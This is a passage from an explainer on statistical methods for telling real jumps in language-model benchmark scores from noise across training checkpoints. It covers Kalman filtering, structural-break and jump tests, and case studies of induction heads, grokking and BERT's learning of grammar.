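The estimate also leaves out most seed variance, because a seed that raises every score in a run by two points doesn't affect the changes from one checkpoint to the next.

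### How far to move after a surprise

An evaluator who accepts this model can keep a running estimate of ability and update it after each score. The Kalman filter is a standard way to do this, and *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026), a paper on decision-making in changing environments, gives its equations for a random walk plus noise. The main one is:

new estimate = old estimate + *K* × (new score − old estimate)

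The bracket contains the surprise, and *K*, the gain, is the share of it that the evaluator should add to the old estimate. Bigger steps in ability raise the gain because the old estimate goes out of date faster. More noise lowers it because each new score is less reliable.

In the worked example, *K* settles at 0.39. The surprise has a variance of 1.64. Error in the new score contributes 1, the latest step in ability contributes 0.25, and error in the old estimate contributes 0.39. Only the last two justify changing the estimate, and they make up 39% of the total. The filtered estimate has a standard error of 0.62 points, compared with 1 point for a single score.

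Suppose the estimate is 62 and the next score is 66. The filter raises the estimate to 63.6. If the next three scores are 63, 63 and 64, as in the earlier outlier example, the estimate ends at 63.5. If they are 67, 67 and 68, as in the level shift example, it rises to 66.6. A single high score therefore moves the estimate only part of the way, but four in a row bring it most of the way to the new level.

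Once the gain has settled, this is the same as exponential smoothing, a running average in which each older score counts for less. Here the latest score has a weight of 39%, the one before it 24% and the one before that 15%. The economist John Muth showed in 1960 that exponential smoothing gives the best forecast for a random walk with added noise.

Muth's result helps to interpret an experiment by Heineman and colleagues, in which an exponential running average of scores predicted which model would finish ahead better than the latest score did. In a pure random walk, the latest score contains all the useful information in the series, so averaging should make predictions worse. The improvement is therefore fairly good indirect evidence that checkpoint scores contain temporary noise. It does not show that underlying ability follows a random walk, because averaging would also help if ability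 rose along a smooth curve.

### Where the comparison with prices breaks down

Competition removes predictable patterns from prices, but nothing similar happens to benchmark scores. A half-trained model will improve even if everyone expects it to. Developers choose benchmarks partly for this predictability. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), a paper on a small Hindi language model, reports measuring how closely scores followed the number of training steps and dropping benchmarks that were noisy or tracked training poorly.

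A constant upward drift would do little harm, because Lo and MacKinlay allow for one. But models usually learn fast at first and then more slowly, so early changes are mostly above average and later ones mostly below. This makes it look as if each change tends to be followed by a similar one. If the drift in the worked example falls steadily from one point per checkpoint to zero, the four-step ratio rises from 0.33 to about 0.45. The noise estimate barely changes, from 1 point to 0.96, but the estimated standard deviation of the steps in ability rises from 0.5 to 0.7, because part of the ordinary learning curve now looks like random movement in ability.

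The filter also lags when scores are rising. With a steady gain of one point per checkpoint, its estimate would be about 1.6 points too low. An evaluator can add a trend to the filter to account for this, but if there are several runs of the same recipe, it may be better to subtract their average score at each checkpoint and test what remains.

The amount of noise also changes during training. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and smaller updates tend to produce steadier scores. Suppose the standard deviation of the noise is 1.5 points in the first half of a run and 0.5 in the second. An estimate from the whole run would be about 1.1 points. A two-point jump near the end would then look like 1.2 standard deviations when it is really 2.3. Lo and MacKinlay have a version of their test that allows the variance to change, so evaluators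 can still use it to check whether changes are correlated. But a single threshold for suspicious jumps won't work for the whole run, so the evaluator needs a separate noise estimate for each stage of training.

Scores also cannot go above 100%, whereas a random walk has no limits. One remedy is to use the logit, the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. On this scale, a rise from 95 to 96% is as large as one from 50 to about 56%. The quality-control paper *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) uses a random walk in the logit to track a changing defect rate from batches of 500 items. The same approach would suit a 500-question benchmark. If all the scores lie between, say, 55 and 65%, the original scale works almost as well.

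Correlated errors distort the estimates more. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so luck that raises one score may also raise the next. If each error in the worked example has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, the covariance of successive changes shrinks from −1 to −0.25. Roll's method then gives a noise level of 0.5 points instead of 1, and the estimated steps in ability grow from 0.5 to about 0.9 because the method counts some of the slowly fading luck as ability.

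The noise estimate is still useful as a lower limit when errors fade in this way. Using only every fourth checkpoint would reduce the correlation between neighbouring errors to about 0.06 and bring the estimate back to 0.94 points, but the estimate would be less precise because only 12 changes would remain.

Finally, developers give every checkpoint the same questions, so the scores share an item-sampling error. This error cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so Roll's method can't detect it. The error can also change slowly, for instance if training improves the model most on topics that are over-represented in the test, and the method then counts that change as a step in ability. Conclusions about noise on this set of questions still hold, but an evaluator who wants to generalise to other questions has to add the item-sampling error to the noise estimate separately.

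*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) studied image classifiers trained repeatedly with different seeds. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, but some seeds gave more than 95%, which meant over 10% fewer errors. After long training, however, doing well on one set of test images hardly predicted doing well on another. Similarly, the checkpoint that scores best on a fixed benchmark may not do better on other test questions.

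### Random walks and significance tests in training research

Researchers have used random walks to describe training for years, but mostly for a model's weights. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) compares the weights to a particle wandering over a rough landscape. In this model, the typical distance from the start grows with a power of the logarithm of time, much more slowly than in an ordinary random walk, where it grows with the square root of time. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) also describes movement that differs from an ordinary random walk, and attributes the difference to the fractal-like shape of the landscape.

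We can infer little about scores from these results, because weights can change without changing any answers. *Train longer, generalize better* points out that in some networks, multiplying the weights going into a neuron by any positive number and dividing the outgoing weights by the same number doesn't affect the network's performance.

The closest published use of the random-walk-plus-noise model is in *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which chooses problems for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model practises on problems and receives rewards for correct answers. It learns little from problems it always solves or always fails. To find problems between these extremes, the paper treats the logit of the model's success rate on each problem as a random walk and tracks it with a Kalman filter. It ties the variance of the steps to the size of the latest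 weight update, so uncertainty grows faster when the model is changing faster. The same idea could help with benchmark scores when the learning rate falls.

Their method saved computation by using 83% fewer practice attempts to train a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model than a method that first tries out a large pool of problems. The average score on six mathematics tests was also 0.12 points higher. These results show that the random-walk model is useful for choosing problems. They are weaker evidence that success rates follow a random walk, because Zhu and colleagues assumed one and did not compare it with other kinds of movement. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) describes a similar filter, which tracks how much the model being trained can learn from each problem during training.

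Other researchers have applied significance tests to training curves to decide when to stop training or lower the learning rate. Terry, Jayakumar and De Alwis (2021), in *Statistically Significant Stopping of Neural Network Training*, reasoned that once a network stops learning, changes in its test accuracy should look like random noise with a mean of zero. Their rule stopped training when recent accuracy scores seemed to follow a normal distribution and the changes averaged about zero. They later added a disclaimer that the test was invalid because it relied on accepting a null hypothesis. Failing to detect anything beyond noise does not show that only noise is present. The same mistake is easy to make with a Dickey–Fuller test, especially on a short run.

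Terry and colleagues also note that a network that has stopped improving will usually start learning again if the developer lowers the learning rate. A flat stretch of scores may therefore poorly predict scores after the training settings change.

*Statistical Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2020) describes a rule that fits a straight line to recent values of the training loss and lowers the learning rate unless the line is clearly falling. This rule also treats a lack of evidence for progress as a reason to act, but that is easier to defend here because the rule only has to produce good training decisions, while someone announcing a jump in ability has to be right about what happened.

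Researchers could use existing data to test whether benchmark scores behave like a random walk. Heineman and colleagues released results for 3,200 intermediate checkpoints of their 20 one-billion-parameter models. Some of their published figures aren't enough to distinguish a random walk from independent noise without the order of the scores. For example, ARC-Challenge scores had a range of 1.7 points over 30 checkpoints. Independent noise with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points would typically produce that range, and so would a pure random walk with steps of about 0.2 points. But neighbouring scores would typically differ by 0.6 points with independent noise and only 0.2 with a random walk, so the individual scores should make it fairly easy to tell which is closer to the truth.

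Training the same recipe with several seeds allows another test. If luck accumulates as in a random walk, the variance between these runs should grow in proportion to training length, whereas it should level off if luck fades quickly. Madaan and colleagues had suitable data but averaged seed variance over all their checkpoints, which hides any growth.

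## How do tests for structural breaks work, and when do they mislead?

Tests for structural breaks look for a change in the process that generates the scores by comparing how well a model fits the data with and without a break. In the random-walk-plus-noise model, scores can move a long way without such a change. The tests work best on long series with independent errors, but series of benchmark scores are often both short and affected by dependent errors.

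### A breakpoint known in advance

Suppose a developer adds new training data after checkpoint 5. The scores are 50, 52, 51, 53 and 54 before the change, and 58, 58, 60, 60 and 62 after it. The usual test for a break at a date fixed beforehand comes from Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*. It has three steps:

1. Fit one straight line to all ten scores and add up the squared distances between the scores and the line. This sum of squared residuals (SSR) is 8.07.
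2. Fit one line to the first five scores and another to the last five. Their SSRs are 1.90 and 1.20, or 3.10 in total.
3. Work out whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain.

The third step is necessary because two lines always fit at least as well as one. The F statistic allows for this:

F = ((SSR of one line − SSR of two lines) / *k*) / (SSR of two lines / (*n* − 2*k*))

Here *n* is the number of scores and *k* is the number of coefficients in each line, which is two (a level and a slope). The top of the fraction is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, and the bottom is an estimate of the noise variance. For these scores, F is 4.8. If there were no break, and the errors were independent and normally distributed with constant variance, F would exceed 5.14 only 5% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the probability of an F of at least 4.8 (the p-value) is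 0.057, so the evaluator narrowly fails to reject the null hypothesis of no break at the 5% level.

This version tests for any change in the line. An evaluator who expected only a level shift could instead fit two parallel lines, which use one fewer coefficient than two unrestricted lines and have an SSR of 3.15, hardly worse. F rises to 10.9 and the p-value falls to 0.013, with an estimated shift of about 2.9 points. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, note that valid restrictions of this kind make tests more powerful. But the evaluator must choose the restriction before seeing the scores, because choosing whichever version gives the smaller p-value would produce extra false alarms.

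### Searching for the breakpoint

Often nobody knows when a break might have happened. In 1960 the economist Richard Quandt proposed computing the statistic at every possible breakpoint and taking the largest value. In 1993 Donald Andrews worked out how large that maximum tends to be when there is no break. The method is now called the Quandt–Andrews or sup-F test.

The largest test statistic across many dates needs a stricter cut-off than the statistic at a single date, because each extra date is another chance for noise to produce a large value. For a change in one coefficient in a long series, the 5% cut-off at a single date is 3.84. An evaluator who searched the middle 70% of the series and applied that cut-off to the largest statistic would find a "break" in roughly 40% of series that had none.

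The correct cut-off is a little under 9, though published figures differ slightly. *Lectures on Structural Change* (Zivot, 2003) gives the 1993 value as 8.85. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003), a correction to the original paper, gives 8.68. The error affected only the figures for eight coefficients, but Andrews also re-simulated the others, with 100,000 repetitions instead of 10,000. *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test* (Anatolyev and Kosenok, 2009) calculates the value without simulation and gets 8.86, so the 1993 figure was closer than the corrected one. Simulated values tend to be too low, partly because simulations check a continuous process only at separate points and can miss its peaks.

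An evaluator who notices a jump on a chart and then runs a Chow test at that date has also searched for a breakpoint, even without computing any other statistic. In the ten-score example, seven possible breakpoints leave at least two scores on each side. The level-shift statistic is largest between checkpoints 5 and 6, where the developer changed the data. If the evaluator had found that date by searching, multiplying the p-value by seven would be a safe correction, which gives 0.09. The evidence for a break is therefore much stronger if the developer can show that the date came from the training log.

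Analysts usually don't test for breaks in the first and last 15% of the series, a practice called trimming. A segment with very few scores gives an unreliable fit, and *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* notes that without trimming the conventional statistics grow without limit as the series gets longer. With 5% trimming, Anatolyev and Kosenok's cut-off rises to 9.90. But trimming also rules out breaks in the most recent releases, the period that interests evaluators most. In a series of 20 releases, 15% trimming excludes any break that leaves fewer than three releases after it.

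The test also produces an estimated breakpoint, the date at which the SSR is smallest. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lectures, gives a formula for its uncertainty. For a level shift with independent errors, the 95% interval extends on each side by about:

11 × (standard deviation of the noise / size of the shift)²

A shift as large as the noise can be dated only to within 11 checkpoints, while one three times as large can be dated to within about one. Adding earlier or later checkpoints doesn't help, because only scores near the break contain much information about its date. Casini and Perron report that such intervals are too narrow when breaks are small.

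### Several breaks

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method in 1998 to series with several breaks at unknown dates. For a given number of breaks, their procedure finds the dates that give the smallest total SSR. Five breaks among 50 checkpoints can be placed in about 1.9 million ways, but there are only 1,275 possible segments, so a computer can fit each segment once and then find the best combination.

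In *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, Boldea and Hall (2025) describe the usual way to choose the number of breaks. The analyst tests no breaks against one, then one against two, and so on until the next break is not significant. They suggest a 1% significance level for each of up to five tests, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at or below 5%.

This sequence of tests can stop too early. If a score rises by four points and later falls back by four, perhaps because someone changed the prompt format and then restored it, a model with one break may fit little better than a model with none. Casini and Perron therefore recommend starting with a "double maximum" test, which compares no breaks with any number up to a limit, often five. If that test finds a break, the sequence can start from one break instead of zero.

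The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is an alternative to this series of tests. It adds a penalty for complexity to a measure of how badly the model fits:

BIC = *n* × ln(SSR / *n*) + number of estimated quantities × ln(*n*)

The analyst chooses the model with the lowest BIC. In the ten-score example, including a level shift lowers the first term by 9.4, but estimating the shift's size and date adds a penalty of 4.6. BIC is therefore 4.8 lower with the break, a difference people usually treat as fairly strong evidence for one.

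That penalty is probably too small. A breakpoint can fit chance patterns more easily than an ordinary coefficient, because the analyst picks the best of many dates. Boldea and Hall describe a modified BIC that counts each breakpoint as three coefficients. The penalty in the example then rises to 9.2, and the preference for a break almost disappears. In one set of simulations they cite, the modified criterion worked better than sequential testing when errors were correlated over time. Earlier simulations had favoured sequential testing, but they compared it with versions of BIC that used other penalties.

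Neither method can reliably identify many breaks in a short series. With 20 scores and 15% trimming, a segment may contain only three scores, and a line with two coefficients will pass close to almost any three.

### Tests for one outsized change

Financial economists often want to know whether a single price movement was a jump or just a large ordinary fluctuation. Ole Barndorff-Nielsen and Neil Shephard proposed a way to tell in 2004, based on two measures of variation:

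sum of squares = sum of (change at *t*)²

bipower variation = (*π*/2) × sum of |change at *t*| × |change at *t* − 1|

When changes are independent and normally distributed, the sum of their squares is about equal to the bipower variation. A jump adds much more to the sum of squares, where its size is squared, than to the bipower variation, where it is multiplied only by the neighbouring changes, which are usually small. A sum of squares well above the bipower variation is therefore evidence of a jump.

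Suzanne Lee and Per Mykland proposed a related test in 2008 that identifies which change was the jump. It divides each change by the local volatility, estimated from the bipower variation of the changes just before it. A two-point change may count as a jump in a quiet period but not in a noisy one. The cut-off rises with the number of changes the analyst checks. For 49 independent, normally distributed changes with a known volatility, it would be about 3.3 standard deviations, compared with 1.96 for a single change.

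Both methods assume that the recorded price is very close to the true one, so they handle temporary measurement error poorly. The table shows the score changes in two invented series. In the first, the score jumps by six points and stays up. In the second, one faulty evaluation is six points too high and the next score returns to normal.

| Changes in score | Sum of squares | Bipower variation |
|---|---|---|
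| 1, −1, 1, −1, 6, 1, −1, 1 | 43 | 27 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1, 6, −6, 1, −1 | 78 | 82 |

The lasting jump produces a gap between the two measures. The faulty evaluation produces no gap because its two large changes are consecutive, so bipower variation multiplies them together. The Lee–Mykland test would probably flag both of those changes. Two consecutive flagged changes with opposite signs suggest an outlier, but when the high score first arrives, the evaluator can see only the first change.

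Ordinary noise also hides real jumps. In the earlier random-walk-plus-noise example, ability moved in steps with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but noise raised the standard deviation of the observed changes to 1.5. A three-point jump in ability would be six times the typical step but only twice the typical change in score, well below the cut-off of 3.3. The bipower variation would also be about 10% larger than the sum of squares, and a jump would be visible only if it were big enough to reverse that difference.

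The theory behind bipower variation is designed for prices recorded every few minutes or seconds. As the interval gets shorter, the ordinary changes next to a jump shrink towards zero while the jump stays the same size. Changes between checkpoints are rarely that small. In the first row of the table, the jump adds 36 to the sum of squares, yet the gap between the two measures is only 16. These tests could be useful for dense training logs, but they are of little use for a series of a dozen releases.

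### When breaks and random walks look alike

Perron's 1989 study of national output showed that a trend with one break can be mistaken for a random walk. To see why, suppose 50 scores vary independently around a fixed level with a standard deviation of one point, and the level rises once, by six points, halfway through. Apart from that rise, deviations from the level don't carry over from one score to the next, so *α* in the Dickey–Fuller equation should be −1.

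An analyst who ignores the break will typically get an *α* of about −0.14. Almost all the scores in the second half stay above the overall average, so the scores appear to revert to it only weakly. The estimate is only about 1.9 standard errors below zero, and rejecting a random walk requires about 2.9 in this version of the test, which has no trend. The analyst would usually fail to reject a random walk, although the series has no random-walk component.

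Perron avoided this problem by including breaks at dates he chose in advance. *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks* (Byrne and Perman, 2006) surveys later work, much of which estimates the date from the data. As with the Chow test, it matters whether the date was chosen in advance or found by searching the data. In 1992, Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews allowed for this search and found weaker evidence against a random walk for many of Perron's series.

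A break can also cause the opposite mistake, in which a Dickey–Fuller test wrongly rejects a random walk. *Spurious rejections by Perron tests* (Kim, Leybourne and Newbold, 1999) shows that including a break at the wrong date, or one break when there are two, can cause this mistake for a wider range of true break dates than ignoring breaks.

Random walks can appear to contain trends and breaks. In 1974, Clive Granger and Paul Newbold generated pairs of unrelated random walks and used one to predict the other. The usual test found a significant relationship about three-quarters of the time. Similarly, a straight line fitted to a random walk appears to explain most of its movement, because the walk's expected squared distance from the best-fitting line is only 40% of its expected squared distance from its average.

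To see how a random walk produces a false break, suppose an evaluator tests for a change in level halfway through a random walk of *n* scores, whose steps have variance *s*². The difference between the averages of the two halves has an expected square of about *ns*²/3. The expected variance within each half is about *ns*²/12. The F statistic is *n*/4 times the squared difference, divided by the variance within halves. With the expected values put in, that gives:

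F ≈ (*n*/4) × (*ns*²/3) / (*ns*²/12) = *n*

With 50 scores, a typical F would be in the tens even though there is no break and the cut-off is about 4. F grows with the length of the series, so a longer series makes a false alarm more likely. Searching for the break date with the Quandt–Andrews test raises the chance further. A related example from Zivot uses 200 simulated observations in which the effect of one variable on another drifted as a random walk. The largest F was 113, at observation 77, and an analyst could easily have reported a sharp break there.

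One remedy is to test the changes in scores instead of their levels. If ability follows a random walk and there is little noise, the changes are independent. A level shift then appears as a single unusually large change, and a slope change appears as a lasting difference in the average change. In the ten-score example, the rise from 54 to 58 is four points, while the other eight changes average one point. The difference is 2.4 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.05. This is weaker evidence of a jump than the p-value of 0.013 from the test that assumed independent errors around a line.

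The evaluator may not know which assumption is right. Casini and Perron describe tests for a slope change that are valid under either one. One test combines a statistic computed from the scores with one computed from the changes between scores, and gives more weight to whichever suits the data. But these tests rely on theory for long series, and with ten scores it is hard to tell which assumption fits better. A cautious evaluator would report the p-value under each assumption and rely only on a break that is significant under both.

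### One score after the breakpoint

An unusually high score from a new model could be an outlier, a level shift or the start of a slope change. People often want to interpret the score as soon as it comes out, but they can't tell which it is from that score alone.

Suppose there are *m* earlier scores and one new one. All three explanations have the same form:

score at *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *D* + error

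The only difference is in *D*, which is 0 for all the earlier scores and takes these values afterwards:

| Explanation | *D* at *m* + 1 | *D* at *m* + 2 | *D* at *m* + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Level shift | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope change | 1 | 2 | 3 |

When the data end at *m* + 1, *D* is a row of zeros followed by a single 1 in all three equations. The equations are therefore identical and give the same coefficients, fitted values and SSR. No F test or BIC comparison can distinguish between them, however long the earlier series is. In each, *c* equals the gap between the new score and the old trend.

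Testing the new model again can show that the first evaluation was lucky. If the score stays above the old trend, the evaluator still doesn't know whether the next model will keep that gap. More questions and more earlier checkpoints wouldn't settle this either, because they only measure the gap more precisely. Forecasts therefore depend on the type of break assumed. If the new score is four points above the old trend, the predicted gap ten releases later is zero for an outlier, four points for a level shift and 44 points for a slope change that adds four points per release.

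Even the existence of a gap may be uncertain. As Chow explains, with only one new observation his test checks whether that observation falls inside a prediction interval. The first five scores in the example have a trend of 0.9 points per checkpoint, which predicts 54.7 for checkpoint 6. The 95% prediction interval is wide, from 51.0 to 58.4, because five scores are too few to estimate the trend and the noise precisely. The actual score of 58 falls just inside this interval.

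The explanations gradually become easier to tell apart as more scores come in. Suppose we knew the 0.9-point trend exactly from a long earlier history. The scores of 58, 58, 60, 60 and 62 are then 3.3, 2.4, 3.5, 2.6 and 3.7 points above it. The table shows the SSR for each explanation at its best value of *c*.

| Explanation | 1 new score | 2 new scores | 3 new scores | 5 new scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
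| Outlier | 0 | 5.8 | 18.0 | 38.5 |
| Level shift | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Slope change | 0 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 8.3 |

If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the evaluator can convert these figures into relative likelihoods. The data are about 15 times as likely under a level shift as under an outlier after two scores, and thousands of times as likely after three. A slope change is harder to rule out. The data are about five times as likely under a level shift as under a slope change after two scores, six times as likely after three and 34 times as likely after five.

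With only five earlier scores, the evaluator also has to estimate the old trend, so it takes more new scores to tell the three explanations apart. After three new scores, the sum of squared residuals is 5.3 for an outlier, 2.6 for a level shift and 5.4 for a slope change. The level shift still fits best, but the other two explanations become more plausible if the old trend was steeper than estimated from the first five scores.

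*End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2003) describes a test that works even when only one observation follows the possible break. Chow's test needs independent, normally distributed errors to handle such a short period. Andrews's test compares the latest deviation with deviations over equally short periods earlier in the series, so it estimates from the data how often such a deviation occurs. It still needs a reasonable number of earlier periods. With ten earlier scores, the strongest possible result is that the new deviation is larger than all ten others, which would happen by chance about one time in eleven. A significant result would show that something unusual had happened but would not identify its type.

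### Cut-offs for short series

Published cut-offs for the Quandt–Andrews test assume a very long series, which lets the analyst estimate the noise level almost exactly. With 10 or 20 scores, the noise estimate is quite uncertain. If it is too low, the F statistic is too high, and the evaluator may mistake a chance fluctuation for a break.

A Chow test produces too many false alarms on a short series if it uses the cut-off for long ones. For a test that fits two lines with a known breakpoint, the long-series cut-off for F is 3.0, which should produce false alarms 5% of the time. The true rate is 7.8% with 20 scores and 12.5% with ten. The relative increase is larger for stricter cut-offs. With ten scores, a cut-off that should give false alarms 1% of the time gives them 6.1% of the time.

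When the breakpoint is known, the evaluator can use the exact F distribution, which gave the earlier cut-off of 5.14. The Quandt–Andrews test has no equally simple exact cut-off for short series. Its long-series cut-off for two coefficients is equivalent to an F of 5.86. In a long series, chance would produce a value that high at any one date only 0.3% of the time, so the test can search many dates and still keep its overall false-positive rate at 5%. With ten scores, chance would produce it 3.9% of the time, so a single date accounts for most of that 5%.

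Hansen points out that the tabulated cut-offs require explanatory variables with a stable distribution, which a time trend lacks because it keeps rising. Changes in the noise level during training can also distort the test.

Tests for structural breaks can mislead even on series much longer than most sets of benchmark scores. Hansen tested for a break in a seven-coefficient model of US economic growth, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The p-value was 0.008 using the standard cut-offs, which looks like strong evidence of a break, but 0.106 when he simulated the test statistic's distribution instead.

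Simulation replaces the published table with one made for the series at hand:

1. Fit the model without a break and record its residuals.
2. Generate an artificial series from that model, with the same number of scores at the same dates and with random errors like those in the data.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on the artificial series, including the search over breakpoints, and save the largest statistic.
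4. Do this at least 1,000 times.
5. Calculate the share of artificial series whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

The third step has to repeat every choice the evaluator made after seeing the data. If the evaluator looked at six benchmarks and reported the one with the biggest jump, each simulation should generate six benchmarks and keep the biggest jump. With 1,000 simulations, an estimated p-value of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007, so it is worth running more when the result is close to the cut-off.

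Boldea and Hall recommend always using simulated cut-offs of this kind, even when published ones are available. One method they describe, the wild bootstrap, creates artificial errors by multiplying each residual by a random number, such as +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each error keeps its original size and place in the series, so the simulation preserves changes in the noise level. Ten scores allow only 1,024 patterns of signs, and reversing every sign leaves the F statistic unchanged, so the simulation can produce at most 512 different values. That is enough for a rough p-value, but the method also assumes that the ten residuals fully represent the size of future errors.

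The simulation also depends on the null model. The wild bootstrap described here assumes that errors are uncorrelated over time. If the scores follow a random walk, artificial series with independent errors around a line will wander too little, and the simulated cut-off will be too low. The evaluator can instead generate series from the random-walk-plus-noise model, using estimates of its two variances. Those estimates are very imprecise for short series, so the evaluator should try several plausible values. If a break is significant with independent errors but not when ability can wander by half a point per checkpoint, the conclusion depends on an assumption that the evaluator can't test with only ten scores.

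## When does a jump inside one training run survive testing?

Researchers studying a training run can collect much more evidence than ten scores by saving hundreds of checkpoints, repeating the run with other seeds, looking for a matching change inside the model, and altering the training to see whether the jump moves. Three sudden changes have held up well under such tests: the formation of induction heads, grokking, and the language model BERT's learning of grammar. How sudden they look depends on what the researchers measured, and many recent claims of "phase transitions" in training have much less supporting evidence.

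### Induction heads

Language models contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a passage contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, the head makes "Dursley" more likely to come next.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by comparing the loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. The difference rose from less than 0.15 nats (the natural unit of loss) to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed roughly constant. At 0.4 nats, a model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as early on. This rise took up perhaps 1–2% of training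 for the large models. Small models went through the same rise between about 1 and 3 billion tokens.

Induction heads formed in the same window, but that is only a correlation. Two interventions strengthen the case that they caused the jump. An induction head normally needs two layers of attention, and one-layer models never made the jump. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models made the jump, and two-layer models made it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all their in-context learning.

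Individual predictions also changed in a way that fits this explanation and that noise would not produce. Models became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had appeared before, and worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues relied more on models of different sizes, architectures and training data than on repeated seeds. Their evidence is weaker for the large models, which had no ablations (tests that remove a component) and only about 15 checkpoints each, saved at steps that doubled each time. For the four smaller models in this group, the checkpoints nearest the jump came at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one fell inside the window. They also accept that a broader change, such as learning to combine layers, could have produced both the induction heads and the better predictions.

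*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also found that a sudden fall in loss coincided with the formation of induction heads. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues studied a simplified model and found that movement along three dimensions of its parameter space accounted for the emergence of induction heads. The time this took grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length would roughly quadruple the time.

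### Grokking

A network groks when it memorizes its training examples and then, much later, starts answering new ones correctly. Power, Burda and colleagues discovered this in small transformers trained on tables of arithmetic and other operations (*Grokking*, 2022). In their best-known example, division modulo 97, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on unseen examples took almost a million steps to catch up. They repeated most experiments with three seeds.

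The rise looks sudden partly because the chart shows training steps on a logarithmic axis. Accuracy on new examples improved little before step 100,000 and approached 100% near step 1,000,000, so on a linear axis the rise could take up most of the run.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They used 30% of all possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. In all five seeds, test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Item-sampling error can't explain this rise, because the test included every remaining pair.

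The network had learned to add by rotating around a circle. It represents each number *a* as an angle *wa*, combines the angles for *a* and *b*, and scores each possible answer *c* by:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. Wrong answers can come close to 1 at a single frequency *w*, but the network adds the results for five frequencies, which makes the correct answer stand out. Removing these frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% slightly improved it.

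Because they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could track its development with two measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when it can use only the five key frequencies. Excluded loss is its loss on the training examples when it can't use those frequencies, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorization. In the main run, the network memorized the training data in the first 1,400 epochs. It then built the rotation method gradually until about epoch 9,400, while test loss stayed flat. Test loss fell suddenly only after that, as the network removed what it had memorized.

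The jump in test accuracy was therefore real, but the network had been developing the method behind it for thousands of epochs. Tracking that development doesn't yet provide an early warning, because the researchers had to analyse the finished network to know which frequencies to measure. They also had no general way to predict when the jump would come. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) later gave a theoretical account of how such frequencies emerge from random starting weights in two-layer networks.

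Grokking also depends on the training setup. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, or another form of regularization. With enough training data, accuracy on training and unseen examples rose together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks.

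### Grammar in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied a more realistic case in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They trained BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, three times with different random seeds. In each run the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of the fall, some attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically related words, such as verbs and their objects. Soon afterwards, scores began to climb on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 grammar tests in which the model has to prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one.

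To test whether the attention pattern mattered, the researchers added a penalty that suppressed it throughout training. The model then showed no clear break in its grammar scores. After 100,000 steps it scored 67% on BLiMP, compared with 74% for ordinary BERT. That gap is only about two standard errors, so its size is uncertain. The timing also suggests that the pattern mattered. When the researchers suppressed the pattern briefly and then allowed it, it appeared at a different time, and the grammar gains still came after it.

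Comparing finished models would have missed this relationship. Among 25 BERT models trained with different seeds, those with more of the attention pattern did not have better grammar scores. One possible reason is that the pattern only has to pass some threshold, and all the finished models had passed it.

The team also checked whether the scoring rule or unusually large training steps had produced the jump. The jump remained when they replaced accuracy with continuous scores, and when they measured progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by the number of steps.

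### A formula that always finds a break

Chen and colleagues located each break with a simple formula. For a score *f* and a chosen distance Δ, the break is the step *t* that maximizes:

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

This is the gain just after *t* minus the gain just before it, so the formula picks the point where improvement speeds up most. It is a reasonable way to date a break that other evidence supports. But some step always has the largest value, even if the scores are pure noise.

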